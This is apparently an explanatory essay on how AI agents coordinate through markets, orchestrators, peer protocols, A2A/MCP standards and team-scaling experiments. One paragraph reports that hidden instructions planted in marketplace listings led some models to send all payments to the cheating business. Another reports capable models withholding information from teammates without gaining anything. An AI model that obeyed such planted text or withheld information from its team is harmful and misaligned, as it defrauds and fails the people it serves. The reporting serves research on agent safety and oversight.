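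Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested for a similar gap using real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees told an interviewing model what they wanted to buy and sell. Each then got an agent with 100 dollars to spend, and the agents traded without consulting the employees. In the market whose trades were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars. One agent bought a snowboard identical to one its user already had.

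Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each participant's agent was equally likely to be Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got 2.68 dollars more on average and an Opus buyer paid 2.45 dollars less, which is 12 to 13 per cent of the average price of about 20 dollars. A broken folding bicycle sold for 65 dollars with Opus as the seller's agent and for 38 with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on its results.

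The weaker buyers lost far more here than in Zhu's experiment, possibly because Zhu's agents could all see a retail price, whereas an item like a broken bicycle has no clear one. The participants mostly didn't notice these losses, and rated deals by both models almost the same for fairness, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is balanced. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. The participants were colleagues trading in a friendly setting, so the experiment provides little evidence about how agents would fare against companies trying to exploit them.

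### A market with hundreds of businesses

In a larger market, an agent also has to decide whom to deal with. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft to study this choice, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. In one version, the customers wanted particular Mexican dishes and amenities such as live music. Their agents could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay. A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the usual price of the dishes, and any other purchase was worth nothing. All searches, messages and payments went through one central server, so the operator of a real market built this way could see them all.

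When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total for customers. They did worse with an ordinary keyword search but still beat a rule that picked the cheapest business with the right menu and ignored amenities.

When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results shown to agents from three to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini contacted more, but its customers were no better off.

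The agents also strongly favoured whichever offer arrived first. Depending on the model and the type of business, they accepted the first offer 60 to 100 per cent of the time and hardly ever accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding first, though it was only 4.5-fold for GPT-4.1 hiring contractors. If agents ignore better offers that arrive later, businesses have more reason to be fast than to be good or cheap, although customers lose nothing when the offers are equally good. A marketplace could correct this by holding all the offers until a deadline and delivering them together, as a sealed-bid auction does.

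Bansal and colleagues also had businesses add fake awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send all payments to the cheating business.

### Agent economies with a border

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose dealing with such problems by designing the whole economy. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets where agents trade. Sandboxes differ in whether someone designed them or they emerged on their own, and in how "permeable" they are, meaning how easily events inside affect the human economy and vice versa. The researchers expect that, without deliberate action, a highly permeable one will emerge by accident, and they fear something like the "flash crash" of 2010, when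 automated trading set off a sudden collapse in share prices.

They suggest giving agents a separate currency, with humans overseeing its exchange for ordinary money. Agents have to buy things for people, so a completely sealed sandbox would be useless, but controlled exchange points could slow the spread of a crisis.

A separate currency could also make auctions fairer. In the charging auction, a rich household can outbid a poor one every night, even if the poor one needs the slot more. Tomašev and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined people with equal budgets bidding for resources. If every household got 20 charging credits a month, D could skip the nights when it doesn't need to drive and outbid A when it does. The result should pass Dworkin's envy test, meaning that no household would prefer another's purchases and leftover credits to its own. If households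 could freely buy credits with euros, the rich one could buy extra, and the budgets would no longer be equal.

Equal budgets don't make the agents equal, because some may use their credits better than others. Tomašev and colleagues cite Zhu's results and acknowledge that more capable agents may have this advantage. An auction in which honest bidding is the best strategy reduces the advantage, since a cheap agent can report a value as well as an expensive one can. Some of the advantage remains because an agent with a monthly budget also has to judge which nights to spend it on.

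The later paper *Distributional AGI Safety* treats market design as a safety measure. Tomašev and colleagues argue that human-level general ability may first appear in a network of narrower agents that buy one another's skills, so testing each agent separately could miss it. The market's rules form the first of four layers of defence, ahead of safeguards on individual agents, monitoring and regulation. Agents would get outside data only through approved gateways, and people would check outputs such as payments or program code before they took effect outside. This would contain a dangerous network but lose much of the speed that makes agents useful. If a market produced 10,000 such outputs an hour and each took a minute to check, about 167 people would have to be checking at once.

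Equal budgets also require someone to decide who counts as a participant, which is harder when agents can be copied. Gurney's simulation had 16 planning agents, each copied once, doing 64 tasks for eight customers. There were 32 suppliers when each copy became a new supplier, but only 16 when the original owners licensed the copies. The agents produced the same plans at the same times in both cases. A market that gave every supplier an equal budget would hand out twice as many budgets under the first rule for the same work.

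The same loophole allows a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many participants, in this case to collect many budgets. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof that a distinct human being stands behind each budget. Some existing systems establish this through a person's connections to people already verified, and another scans the person's iris. The proof need not include a name, since sharing credits fairly among the building's four agents requires only knowing that they belong to four different households.

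## How agents coordinate as peers

Without an orchestrator to collect reports or an auctioneer to collect bids, agents have to share information, settle disagreements and avoid interfering with one another by themselves. Computer scientists developed methods for this long before language models existed, for networks of machines that crash, lag and sometimes send faulty messages.

### Gossip

In a gossip protocol, each agent repeatedly contacts another at random and passes on what it knows. Suppose one of 1,000 agents learns that a charger has broken, and in every round each agent that has heard the news tells one random agent. At first, the number that know roughly doubles each round. Towards the end, most messages reach agents that already know, so the last few take longer to hear. News takes about log₂ *n* + ln *n* rounds to reach all *n* agents, which is 17 rounds for 1,000 agents and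 34 for a million. Gossip needs several thousand messages to reach all 1,000 agents, while a hub needs 999, but the news still spreads if any one agent fails after passing it on.

Agents can also use gossip to find an average. When two agents meet, each replaces its number with the average of the two. The total stays the same, so the numbers converge on the true average. For example, the four households value a charging slot at 9 euros (A), 7 euros (B), 4 euros (C) and 2 euros (D). If A meets B, both hold 8, and if C meets D, both hold 3. When A then meets C, and B meets D, all four hold 5.50, the correct average. With 1,000 agents meeting at random, each needs about 28 exchanges to shrink the typical error by a factor of 1,000.

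If the numbers were the electricity each car needs, the building could learn its total demand this way without anyone compiling a list. The first agent A meets learns A's figure exactly, but later partners see only a blend. But the method depends on every agent following the rule. If D reports 2 at every meeting and never updates, all the other numbers drift towards 2.

The average isn't enough to decide who gets the slots. To decide that, the agents could use gossip to share the two highest values they have heard so far, along with the households' names. Every agent would soon know that A and B should win, but it would also know how much a slot is worth to each of them.

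### Voting and consensus

Voting is easy if every agent receives the same votes, but a faulty agent, whether broken or dishonest, may send a yes to one agent and a no to another.

Suppose agent A tells agent B that it is taking a slot and tells agent C that it isn't. When B and C compare the answers they received, B can't tell whether A gave them different answers or C is misreporting what A said.

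A fourth agent solves the problem. A sends its answer to B, C and D, and each of them repeats it to the other two. B, C and D then each have three reports and follow the majority. If A is faulty, the other three still have the same three reports, so they reach the same decision. If C is faulty, B gets true reports from A and D, which outvote C's false one, and D likewise gets true reports from A and B.

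In 1980, Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved the general rule that guaranteeing agreement when up to *f* agents may be faulty requires at least 3*f* + 1 agents. Tolerating one faulty agent therefore requires four agents in total, and a group of 1,000 can tolerate 333 faulty ones. Agreement means that all the sound agents settle on the same value, and that this is the value the sender sent if the sender is sound. The rule applies to unauthenticated messages, where a recipient knows who sent a message but cannot prove to anyone else what it said.

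If agents sign their messages in a way nobody can forge, B can show C the signed "yes" and expose A's contradiction. The 3*f* + 1 limit then disappears, provided messages arrive within a known time. If delays are unpredictable, the limit applies even with signed messages, because an agent can't tell whether a silent agent is faulty or slow.

Peers need many messages to reach agreement. In the four-agent method, sending A's value takes three messages and repeating it takes six. Sharing all four households' values this way takes 36 messages, where an orchestrator would need four. Every household also learns the others' values. The method only stops A from telling different neighbours different things. If A tells all of them that a slot is worth 20 euros, they will agree on 20 even if that is false.

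The limit also applies regardless of why agents fail. Reid and colleagues note that one flaw in a design can recur in every agent built from it. A thousand copies of one model could therefore exceed the limit of 333 faulty agents all at once, which would be very unlikely with a thousand unrelated machines. There is little evidence on how well these methods work for language models. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, recommend exploring them but leave testing to future work.

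### Marks in a shared environment

Agents can also coordinate without addressing one another. An ant returning with food leaves a scent trail that other ants follow. Ants finish a short route sooner, so they lay more scent on it per hour, and the colony ends up using it although no ant has compared the routes. The biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé named this "stigmergy" in 1959, in his work on termites. Software agents coordinate the same way through a blackboard or a shared code repository, where they look at what others have left and decide what to do next.

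In the building, a noticeboard by the chargers would be enough. B's agent writes "slot 1, until 2 a.m.", and the next agent to look sees that only slot 2 is free. No agent needs to know how many others there are. But slots go to whoever claims them first, so C and D could take both while A is still driving home.

A board also needs rules about writing on it. If two agents read an empty board at the same moment, both may claim slot 1. Mieczkowski and colleagues saw similar conflicts in teams of up to five language-model agents, which shared files while working through 20 small programming tasks. The researchers assigned tasks in advance in some teams and let the agents in others choose their own and message one another. The agents that chose their own tasks edited the same file at once and silently overwrote each other's changes, replaced files that teammates had finished, and started tasks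 before the work those tasks depended on was done. The median number of failed tests was 19, compared with 4 when tasks were assigned.

These teams also sent more messages and spent more rounds discussing the work without completing any. But they were more flexible, because a faster agent could pick up a slow one's unfinished work. The median gap between the slowest agent and the average was 1.42 seconds, compared with 2.64 seconds when tasks were fixed.

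Much of the damage came from having no firm procedure for claiming work. Anthropic's November proof used a task database and separate branches to guard against this. Marks such as claims should also expire. Ant trails fade, so the colony stops returning to food that has gone, but a claim left by a crashed agent can block a slot all night. Programmers therefore often give claims a time limit that the agent has to keep renewing.

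### Trading along a line

Peers can trade too, but only with those they can reach. Suppose the four households' agents form a line, C–D–B–A, and each can deal only with the agents next to it. C and D initially hold the two slots, and each agent buys only for its own household's use.

D values its slot at 2 euros and B would pay up to 7, so D sells to B at a price in between. B's other neighbour, A, would pay up to 9, so B sells the slot to A. After that, no two neighbours can make a deal. C wants at least 4 euros for its slot, but its only neighbour, D, would pay at most 2. A values its slot at 9, and B would pay at most 7.

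| | Households with slots | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | C and D | €6 |
| After D sells to B | C and B | €11 |
| After B sells to A | C and A | €13 |
| Best possible | A and B | €16 |

Every trade left both sides better off, and nobody lied or made a mistake. The result is also better than the 11 euros that drawing lots would yield on average. The missing 3 euros would come from C selling to B, but the two have no link. Each agent has seen only its neighbours' offers, so A knows nothing about C, and C does not know that an agent two places along would pay 7 euros.

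D could act as a dealer, buying C's slot for 5 euros and selling it to B for 6. All three would gain 1 euro. But D would have to pay 5 euros for something worth only 2 to its own household, so it would lose money if B backed out. D could instead pass messages between C and B and let them agree on a price. In either case, D would see both sides' offers, and B and C could not trade without it.

### Two roads

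More links would fix the line, but they don't help when agents know everything and still make choices that are bad for the group. The economist Arthur Pigou described the standard example in 1920. Two roads lead to the same town. The wide road always takes an hour, and the narrow one takes *x* hours, where *x* is the share of drivers using it.

The narrow road never takes longer than an hour, so each driver might as well use it. When everyone does, *x* is 1 and the journey takes everyone an hour. This is an equilibrium, meaning that no driver can save time by switching alone.

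If half the drivers took the wide road instead, they would still need an hour, but the rest would need only half an hour. The average time, *x*² + (1 − *x*), is lowest at this split, where *x* = 1/2 and the average is 3/4 of an hour. No driver would take longer than at the equilibrium, but the split would not last if drivers were free to choose, because anyone on the wide road could save almost half an hour by switching.

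Agents choosing between two servers can face the same problem if one has a fixed waiting time and the other slows down as more agents use it. Faster communication doesn't help, because the agents already know the waiting times. If one owner controlled all the agents, it could send half to each server. Agents with separate owners would need something like a toll. In the road example, a toll worth half an hour on the narrow road would make the two roads equally attractive when each carries half the traffic, but someone would have to set and collect it.

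Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that in any road network where delays rise linearly with traffic, selfish route choices make the average journey at most a third longer than the best possible. Pigou's example reaches this limit. If delays rise more steeply, selfish choices can lengthen the average journey far more.

### What A2A and MCP standardise

To use any of these methods, agents built by different companies need a common way to exchange messages. The main standard is Agent2Agent, or A2A, which Google announced in April 2025 and gave to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host for open software, that June. Ghumare's *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1* reduces it to four objects. An agent card describes what an agent can do and how to reach it. A task is a unit of work, a message carries text, files or data, and an artifact is what the task produces.

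Suppose A has no charging slot one night, and its agent tries a charging company across the city. It fetches the company's agent card from a fixed address on the company's website, logs in by one of the methods listed there and asks for a charger at nine. The company's agent opens a task. It may pause the task to ask what kind of plug the car has, and it returns a booking confirmation when it has finished. A's agent can follow the task's status but cannot see the other agent's reasoning, memory or tools, as Rijo explains in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026).

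The company's agent also has to check its own booking system, and it might use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to do so. Anthropic released MCP in 2024 as a common way for agents to use tools and data. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) describes MCP as the vertical connection from an agent down to its tools, and A2A as the horizontal connection between agents.

Neither standard specifies how a group of agents makes decisions. A2A defines how one agent hands work to another. Developers who want a fleet to use gossip protocols, voting or auctions have to build them on top.

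Both standards were formally well established by late 2026. A2A, which more than 150 organisations back, reached version 1.0 in March. In August it joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation directs. Rijo gives 1.0.1 as the stable version in November, with 1.1 close to release. MCP's current specification dates from July. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *The 2026-07-28 Specification*, put downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month, though such counts include automatic installations and are a poor guide to the number of users.

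Public use of A2A looks much smaller. *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (Lane, 2026) reports a July 2026 search for agent cards at 22,341 web hosts belonging to companies that offer software interfaces. Among the 20,185 hosts that answered, Lane found cards from only 65 providers, or about one provider for every 310 hosts. The count misses agents that companies use only among themselves, since A2A also lets them share cards privately.

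The standards leave several jobs to others, including discovery. A's agent could fetch the company's card because it already had the company's web address. To find chargers whose addresses it doesn't have, it needs a directory, and A2A defines no standard way to query one. Whoever runs a popular directory could decide which chargers agents find.

A2A's handling of identity is also incomplete. Agents use ordinary web logins, which they have to obtain outside the protocol, and a login may identify the agent but not the person it is acting for. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes this problem at the data company Eon, where teams define "active customer" differently, so an agent answering a question needs the identity of the person who asked. A2A had no proper place for this, so Eon's engineers put it in a field meant for grouping messages into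 conversations. This works only because Eon runs both the sending and receiving agents.

MCP has a similar gap. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) explain in *The New MCP Roadmap* that MCP's permission system is built around a person approving access in a browser. That doesn't suit an agent working overnight for someone who is asleep, or one delegating a small part of its authority to a helper. They list a standard for agent identity and delegation as work still to be done. The Linux Foundation has also taken on a separate project, Agent Name Service, meant to give agents verifiable identities and make them easier to find.

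A company can sign its agent card, which shows who issued the card and that nobody has altered it since. But *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* cautions that a signature doesn't prove that the agent is safe or reliable. None of A2A's four objects is a price or a payment, so payment needs a separate arrangement, such as the Agent Payments Protocol that Google published in September 2025.

### One party posing as many

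Weak identity especially damages peer methods because they depend on counting agents. The four households can tolerate one faulty agent only if there really are four of them. If D registers three extra agents, it controls four of the seven votes and wins every majority vote. Under the 3*f* + 1 limit, 1,000 honest agents can reach agreement alongside 499 faulty ones but not 500, and a single attacker could register all 500. Fake agents can also swamp gossip with false numbers or fill a noticeboard with claims.

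John Douceur, a Microsoft researcher, gave the Sybil attack its name in 2002 and examined how a network might resist it without a central authority. One idea is to make each newcomer prove that it has its own computer, for example by solving a hard puzzle within a minute. But someone with a machine 50 times as powerful as the weakest one allowed can pass as 50 participants. The network also has to test everyone at the same time, because otherwise one machine can solve puzzles for any number of identities, one after another.

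If the network instead admits newcomers that, say, three existing members vouch for, an attacker who already controls three identities can admit as many more as it likes. Douceur concluded that an open network can't rule out Sybil attacks without a trusted source of identities, except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal the participants' resources are and how closely they can coordinate the tests.

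Charging for each identity makes the attack more expensive but not impossible. That may be enough when attackers have little to gain, but the fee keeps out poor participants before it stops rich attackers.

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, shows what happens when identities are easy to create. The site soon advertised 1.5 million agents. The security company Wiz found its database open to anyone on the internet, and Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the records listed only 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. There was no limit on how fast anyone could register new agents, so a short program could have created millions.

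People could also post while pretending to be agents. Gal Nagli of Wiz said the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script (Fortune, 2026). The number of accounts is therefore a poor measure of how many agents took part. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia et al., 2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and found about 185,000 active agents, roughly an eighth of the number advertised.

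A person may have good reasons to run 88 agents, but it becomes an attack when each account counts separately, for instance in a vote on which posts others see first. Moltbook's figures show how easy that would have been, but not how many owners did it.

One person could pose as many agents, and the open database also let strangers impersonate other people's agents by exposing the secret tokens that agents used to prove who they were. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out that anyone with an agent's token could act as that agent, deleting its posts or adding malicious instructions.

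The building can avoid both problems fairly easily, because its manager can give each flat a single credential for signing messages and doesn't need to see any bids or votes after that. But a lasting credential makes a household easier to track, and the manager can shut a household out by refusing to issue one.

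## Which arrangement gets more work done

Every message an agent writes or reads takes time and computing power that it could have used on the task. Engineers call this coordination overhead. A team gets more done than one agent only if it gains more from dividing the work than it loses to overhead. A fair experiment therefore has to compare each kind of team with a single agent on a similar budget.

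*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, December 2025) makes this comparison on six sets of tasks. A later version expanded the study to 260 configurations, each combining a model, an arrangement and a set of tasks. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and every arrangement had the same prompts and tools.

The simplest arrangement was a single agent. In the second, three agents worked independently, and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In the third, an orchestrator directed three agents for up to five rounds. In the fourth, three peers debated for three rounds to reach a consensus. The last was a hybrid, with an orchestrator whose workers could also message one another. The average budget was 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, so the agents in a team had to share roughly what a single agent could use alone.

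| Kind of task | Single agent's success rate | Relative change with an orchestrator | Relative change with peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | −6.5% |
| Sequential planning | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

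(The peers' figure for command-line tasks is calculated from the study's model-by-model results.)

In financial analysis, the orchestrator gave one agent the regulatory news, another the company's official filings and a third its operations, then combined their findings. A single agent had to research these one after another and covered less. The success rate was 34.9 per cent with a single agent and 63.1 per cent with the orchestrator.

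The planning tasks required agents to craft objects in the video game Minecraft. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps: looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. The orchestrator split this task into three jobs for three agents, only one of which did anything useful. Of the other two, one researched the recipe, which takes a single step anyway, and the other checked an inventory that all the agents could already see.

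The orchestrated teams gained 28 percentage points on finance and lost 29 on planning. Across all six kinds of task, they succeeded 46.3 per cent of the time, compared with 47.7 per cent for teams of peers and 46.6 per cent for single agents. The choice between an orchestrator and peers therefore mattered much less, on average, than whether the task suited a team.

### What the teams spent on coordination

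Kim and colleagues measured overhead by counting turns, each a round of reasoning and response. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, orchestrated teams took 27.7 and peers took 26.1. The hybrid took 44.3, about six times as many as a single agent, and did slightly worse than either the orchestrated teams or the peers. If each system spread 4,800 tokens evenly over its turns, a single agent would have 667 per turn, an orchestrated team 173 and the hybrid 108.

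Overhead was similar for an orchestrator with three workers and for three peers, but both arrangements have only three links at that size, so the comparison is little evidence about large fleets.

The budgets may also have been less equal than they look. Yang and Shi (2026) point out in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* that the study matched average reasoning tokens and the maximum number of rounds, but describes no limit on the tokens in each attempt. By the study's own figures, orchestrated teams succeeded about as often as single agents but had less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens. Total tokens therefore can't have been equal, even if reasoning tokens were.

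### What "17.2 times the errors" means

The study's most widely quoted figures are that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and orchestrated teams 4.4 times. Peers fell between the two, at 7.8. To get these figures, Kim and colleagues used the tokens in execution traces, the step-by-step records of what the agents did, to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused.

The figures are not ratios of failure rates. A single agent failed on 53.4 per cent of the tasks, so no team could have failed 17 times as often. When Kim and colleagues divided each team's failure rate by the single agent's, they got about 1.1 to 1.3. Using the overall averages, independent agents failed on 63 per cent of tasks, or 1.18 times the single agent's rate, while orchestrated teams failed on 53.7 per cent, almost the same as the single agent.

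The trace figures suggest that an orchestrator's checks reduce wasted work. But the trace measure on its own had no significant effect on success once the analysis controlled for other features of the systems.

### The 45 per cent rule

Kim and colleagues also looked for a rule for deciding when to use a team. They concluded that teams help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45 per cent of the time and hurt when it succeeds more often. A weak agent leaves more mistakes for teammates to correct, while a strong one mainly loses time to coordination.

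The threshold comes from an equation with 20 fitted parameters. In the equation's standardised units, the effect of adding agents is 0.040 − 0.236*b*, where *b* is the single agent's success rate. The effect reaches zero at *b* = 0.17, which converts to a success rate of about 45 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the 0.040 term runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be well above or below 45 per cent.

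The full equation has a cross-validated *R*² of 0.373, so it accounts for about 37 per cent of the variation in results it was not fitted to. A much simpler version, using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360, so the detailed measurements of coordination added very little predictive power.

The equation was better at ranking the arrangements, and correctly predicted the best one in 87 per cent of held-out cases from the same six sets of tasks. It did worse on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. For these it always predicted that the hybrid would do best, but the best result always came from an orchestrator or peers.

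Some of the samples are small, with only 20 software or command-line tasks per configuration. That leaves a typical uncertainty of 20 percentage points either way. GPT-5 nano, for example, solved one of 20 software tasks alone and seven with an orchestrator. The strongest models used to derive the equation were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025 and since superseded.

Other experiments give the rule mixed support. *MECoBench* (2026), a test of agents in simulated physical environments, found that adding a second agent helped weak and mid-level models most, though one family of models performed worse with one.

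Yang and Shi tested the rule on customer service, where an agent must talk to a customer while following a company's policy. They registered their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 simulated conversations about airlines, retail and telecoms. Their team of agents had an orchestrator that spoke to the customer, an agent that used the database and an adviser on policy. The team could use up to four times as many tokens as a fairly long single-agent conversation.

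The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and industry that passed the study's main technical checks, and tied in the other. In two of the 12, the single agent scored clearly below 45 per cent, so the rule predicted that a team would do better, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. In the tied case, changing the model that played the customer gave the team a 10-point lead.

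This result counts against the rule, but also against this particular team's design. The orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and it often ordered actions using the wrong names. When it ordered a change to a record, the database agent carried out the order exactly as written only a quarter of the time. In a small trial, showing the orchestrator the descriptions raised this to 13 of 18 orders. Yang and Shi did not repeat the full experiment with this correction, so a better-designed team might have done much better.

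### Assigning work before it starts

Kim and colleagues measured how often teams succeeded. Mieczkowski and colleagues also measured how long teams took, in the programming experiment where agents that chose their own tasks overwrote one another's files. They defined speedup as one agent's completion time divided by the team's. The median speedup was 1.36 when the researchers assigned tasks in advance and 0.88 when the agents organised themselves. The typical team with preassigned tasks therefore took 26 per cent less time than one agent, while the typical self-organised team took 14 per cent more.

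A rule from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, limits the possible speedup. If a share *p* of the work can run in parallel, *s* agents can speed up the whole job by at most

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If 90 per cent of the work can run in parallel, five agents can be at most 3.6 times as fast as one, and no number of agents can be more than 10 times as fast. If only 20 per cent can, five agents can be at most 1.19 times as fast, and no number can be more than 1.25 times as fast. As Amdahl's law predicts, the preassigned teams gained most on highly parallel work, but even on that work their average speedup was below the law's limit.

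On mostly sequential work, preassigned teams used 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent and had an average speedup of 1.13 times. Larger self-organised teams used more tokens than smaller ones but were no faster.

The comparison favours central control because the researchers knew how the tasks depended on one another and did the planning themselves. A real orchestrator would have to spend time planning, and its plan might be wrong.

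*AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that two coding agents working together did worse than one alone.

### Forty-five agents looking for security flaws

Some work has so few dependencies that agents can hardly interfere with each other. Anthropic tested this in August 2026 by having agents search 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. It gave 45 agents the same instructions, separate machines and a shared forum. The agents chose where to look and reviewed one another's findings, and another agent made the final decision on whether each flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to particular sections of the code.

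With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the forum group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 tokens per flaw. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 310,000 per flaw.

However, the independent agents had to stay within each project's core directories, while about half of the forum group's finds were outside them. Counting only flaws in the core directories, Anthropic judges the two methods comparable. The forum group still comes out somewhat ahead by simple division, at roughly 200,000 tokens per flaw, but this comparison relies on the approximate half and on only 21 finds by the independent agents. Much of the forum group's apparent advantage came from being free to search where flaws were easier to find.

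The independent agents used 6.5 million tokens and found only nine flaws that the forum group had missed. The forum group was still finding flaws at a steady rate, so it could probably have found about 64 more with another 6.5 million tokens. Anthropic considers the methods complementary because only 12 flaws were found by both, but those 12 were more than half of the independent agents' total.

The forum did allow some useful division of labour. Agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw without an orchestrator assigning these roles.

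### A chief executive in name

The work in Anthropic's second trial had many more dependencies. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a browser-based fantasy game. One version of the instructions told the agents to form teams, another specified which teams to form, and a third named one agent as "CEO" and told the others to take assignments from it.

The instructions made little difference. All the games were bad, with confusing controls and action too fast for people to follow. But naming an agent CEO only in the instructions is a weak test of central control. An orchestrator that controls the task list or decides which changes to accept has more power than an agent the others have just been told to obey.

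The choice of model mattered much more. In groups of 80, agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but most never became part of the game, often because they conflicted. The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 had a high acceptance rate while also doing substantial work on shared files. Conclusions about peers based on models from early 2026 may therefore already be out of date.

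### Beyond 100 agents

Agents that read everything their peers write soon have too much to read. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a debating team that answered questions from a large collection of web pages. When the team grew from two agents to 16, its token use rose from 5.6 million to 48.5 million per question, while its accuracy stayed between 28 and 32 per cent.

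Their alternative, ScaleMAS, is a shared store of messages with a search function. An agent publishes a finished piece of work and lists the earlier messages it used. Other agents search the store, and each search returns a limited number of results, however large the fleet. The search ranks messages higher if other agents have built on them. On the web-page questions, eight agents reached 60 per cent accuracy with this ranking and 40.8 per cent without it.

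The system also worked with a recent model, Claude Sonnet 5. Using about 3.5 million tokens per question, eight ScaleMAS agents answered 79.8 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 73 per cent for eight debating agents and 72 per cent for four independent ones.

In the largest trial, up to 128 agents running a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, searched software documentation for pairs of passages that contradict each other. ScaleMAS found 4.1 per cent of the planted contradictions with one agent, 29.4 per cent with 16 and 50.9 per cent with 128. Neither debate nor a blackboard that every agent read in full exceeded 7 per cent with any number of agents. On mathematical proofs, ScaleMAS stopped improving much after 16 agents, at just under 60 per cent.

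Qi and colleagues designed the contradiction task to reward combining information from many agents, which is what their system does best. They also left the orchestrated design out of the 128-agent trial. In smaller trials where agents randomly dropped out, the orchestrated design lost more than half its score when each agent missed one step in five. The ScaleMAS agents could carry on because a missing agent's earlier messages stayed in the store.

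Agents in ScaleMAS never see who wrote a message, but whoever hosts the shared store can. Anthropic's 1,000-agent Fermat team also relied on shared records. The team succeeded, but there was no other arrangement to compare it with, so its success doesn't show that this was the best way to organise the agents.

### Matching the arrangement to the task

When each step of a task depends closely on the last, as in crafting an object in Minecraft or helping a customer, a single agent has the advantage of remembering everything it has done. A team has to pass on that knowledge in messages, which take time to write and leave out details.

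If the work has separate parts that someone can list in advance, as in financial analysis, an orchestrator can assign them and combine the results. When nobody knows where the useful results will be, assigning parts is harder, and agents can benefit from choosing where to look and sharing what they find, as the security trial suggests. The peers' 9.2 per cent gain in web browsing is consistent with this, but it amounts to only about three more correct answers per 100 questions and could be due to chance.

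Agents working on shared files need clear ownership of the work, whether an orchestrator assigns tasks or the agents claim them. Claiming suits tasks whose length is hard to predict. Automatic checking makes it practical to use more agents, as in the Fermat projects.

An orchestrator also has to track each agent's progress, which gets harder with more agents. In *DynaHMRC* (2026), a study of robot teams, a central planner did worse as the number of robots increased, while a system in which each robot planned for itself maintained its performance. In one case the central planner misjudged how much of the work was done, and all the robots stood idle.

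Peng and colleagues tested whether a mixture of central and peer control, which might combine the strengths of both, works better than either alone. Their result is no evidence that it does. They varied the mix on a scale from 0 to 1, trying 13 intermediate settings and the two extremes. An intermediate setting beat both extremes in five of six tests, but if all 15 settings were equally good, an intermediate one would come top by chance 13 times in 15, or in about five of six tests.

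None of these experiments includes an auction or any other market, so they can't show whether markets get more work done than orchestrators or peers. They also give each team's agents a common goal, and even that doesn't guarantee cooperation. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, agents were instructed to maximise their group's revenue and could help one another at no loss to themselves. OpenAI's o3 model achieved 17 per cent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50 per cent. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it.

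When agents serve different principals, replacing them with one efficient agent may not be an option. A single agent could easily assign the building's charging slots, since it would only have to choose the two highest of four values. But the four households have separate agents because each wants one that acts on its behalf, and speed has little to do with it.

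## How errors, conflict and collusion spread under each arrangement

The four households' agents can cause trouble for one another even when they all work as designed. An agent may misread a message, copy a bad habit or receive instructions that conflict with another agent's. The arrangement affects how far the damage spreads and who can stop it.

### A faulty worker and a faulty orchestrator

Suppose D's agent mistakenly reports that a charging slot is worth 20 euros instead of 2. An orchestrator that has seen D's earlier reports may well question the figure. But if the orchestrator itself misreads 2 as 20, D gets the slot, and the other agents have no reason to suspect a mistake because they never saw D's report.

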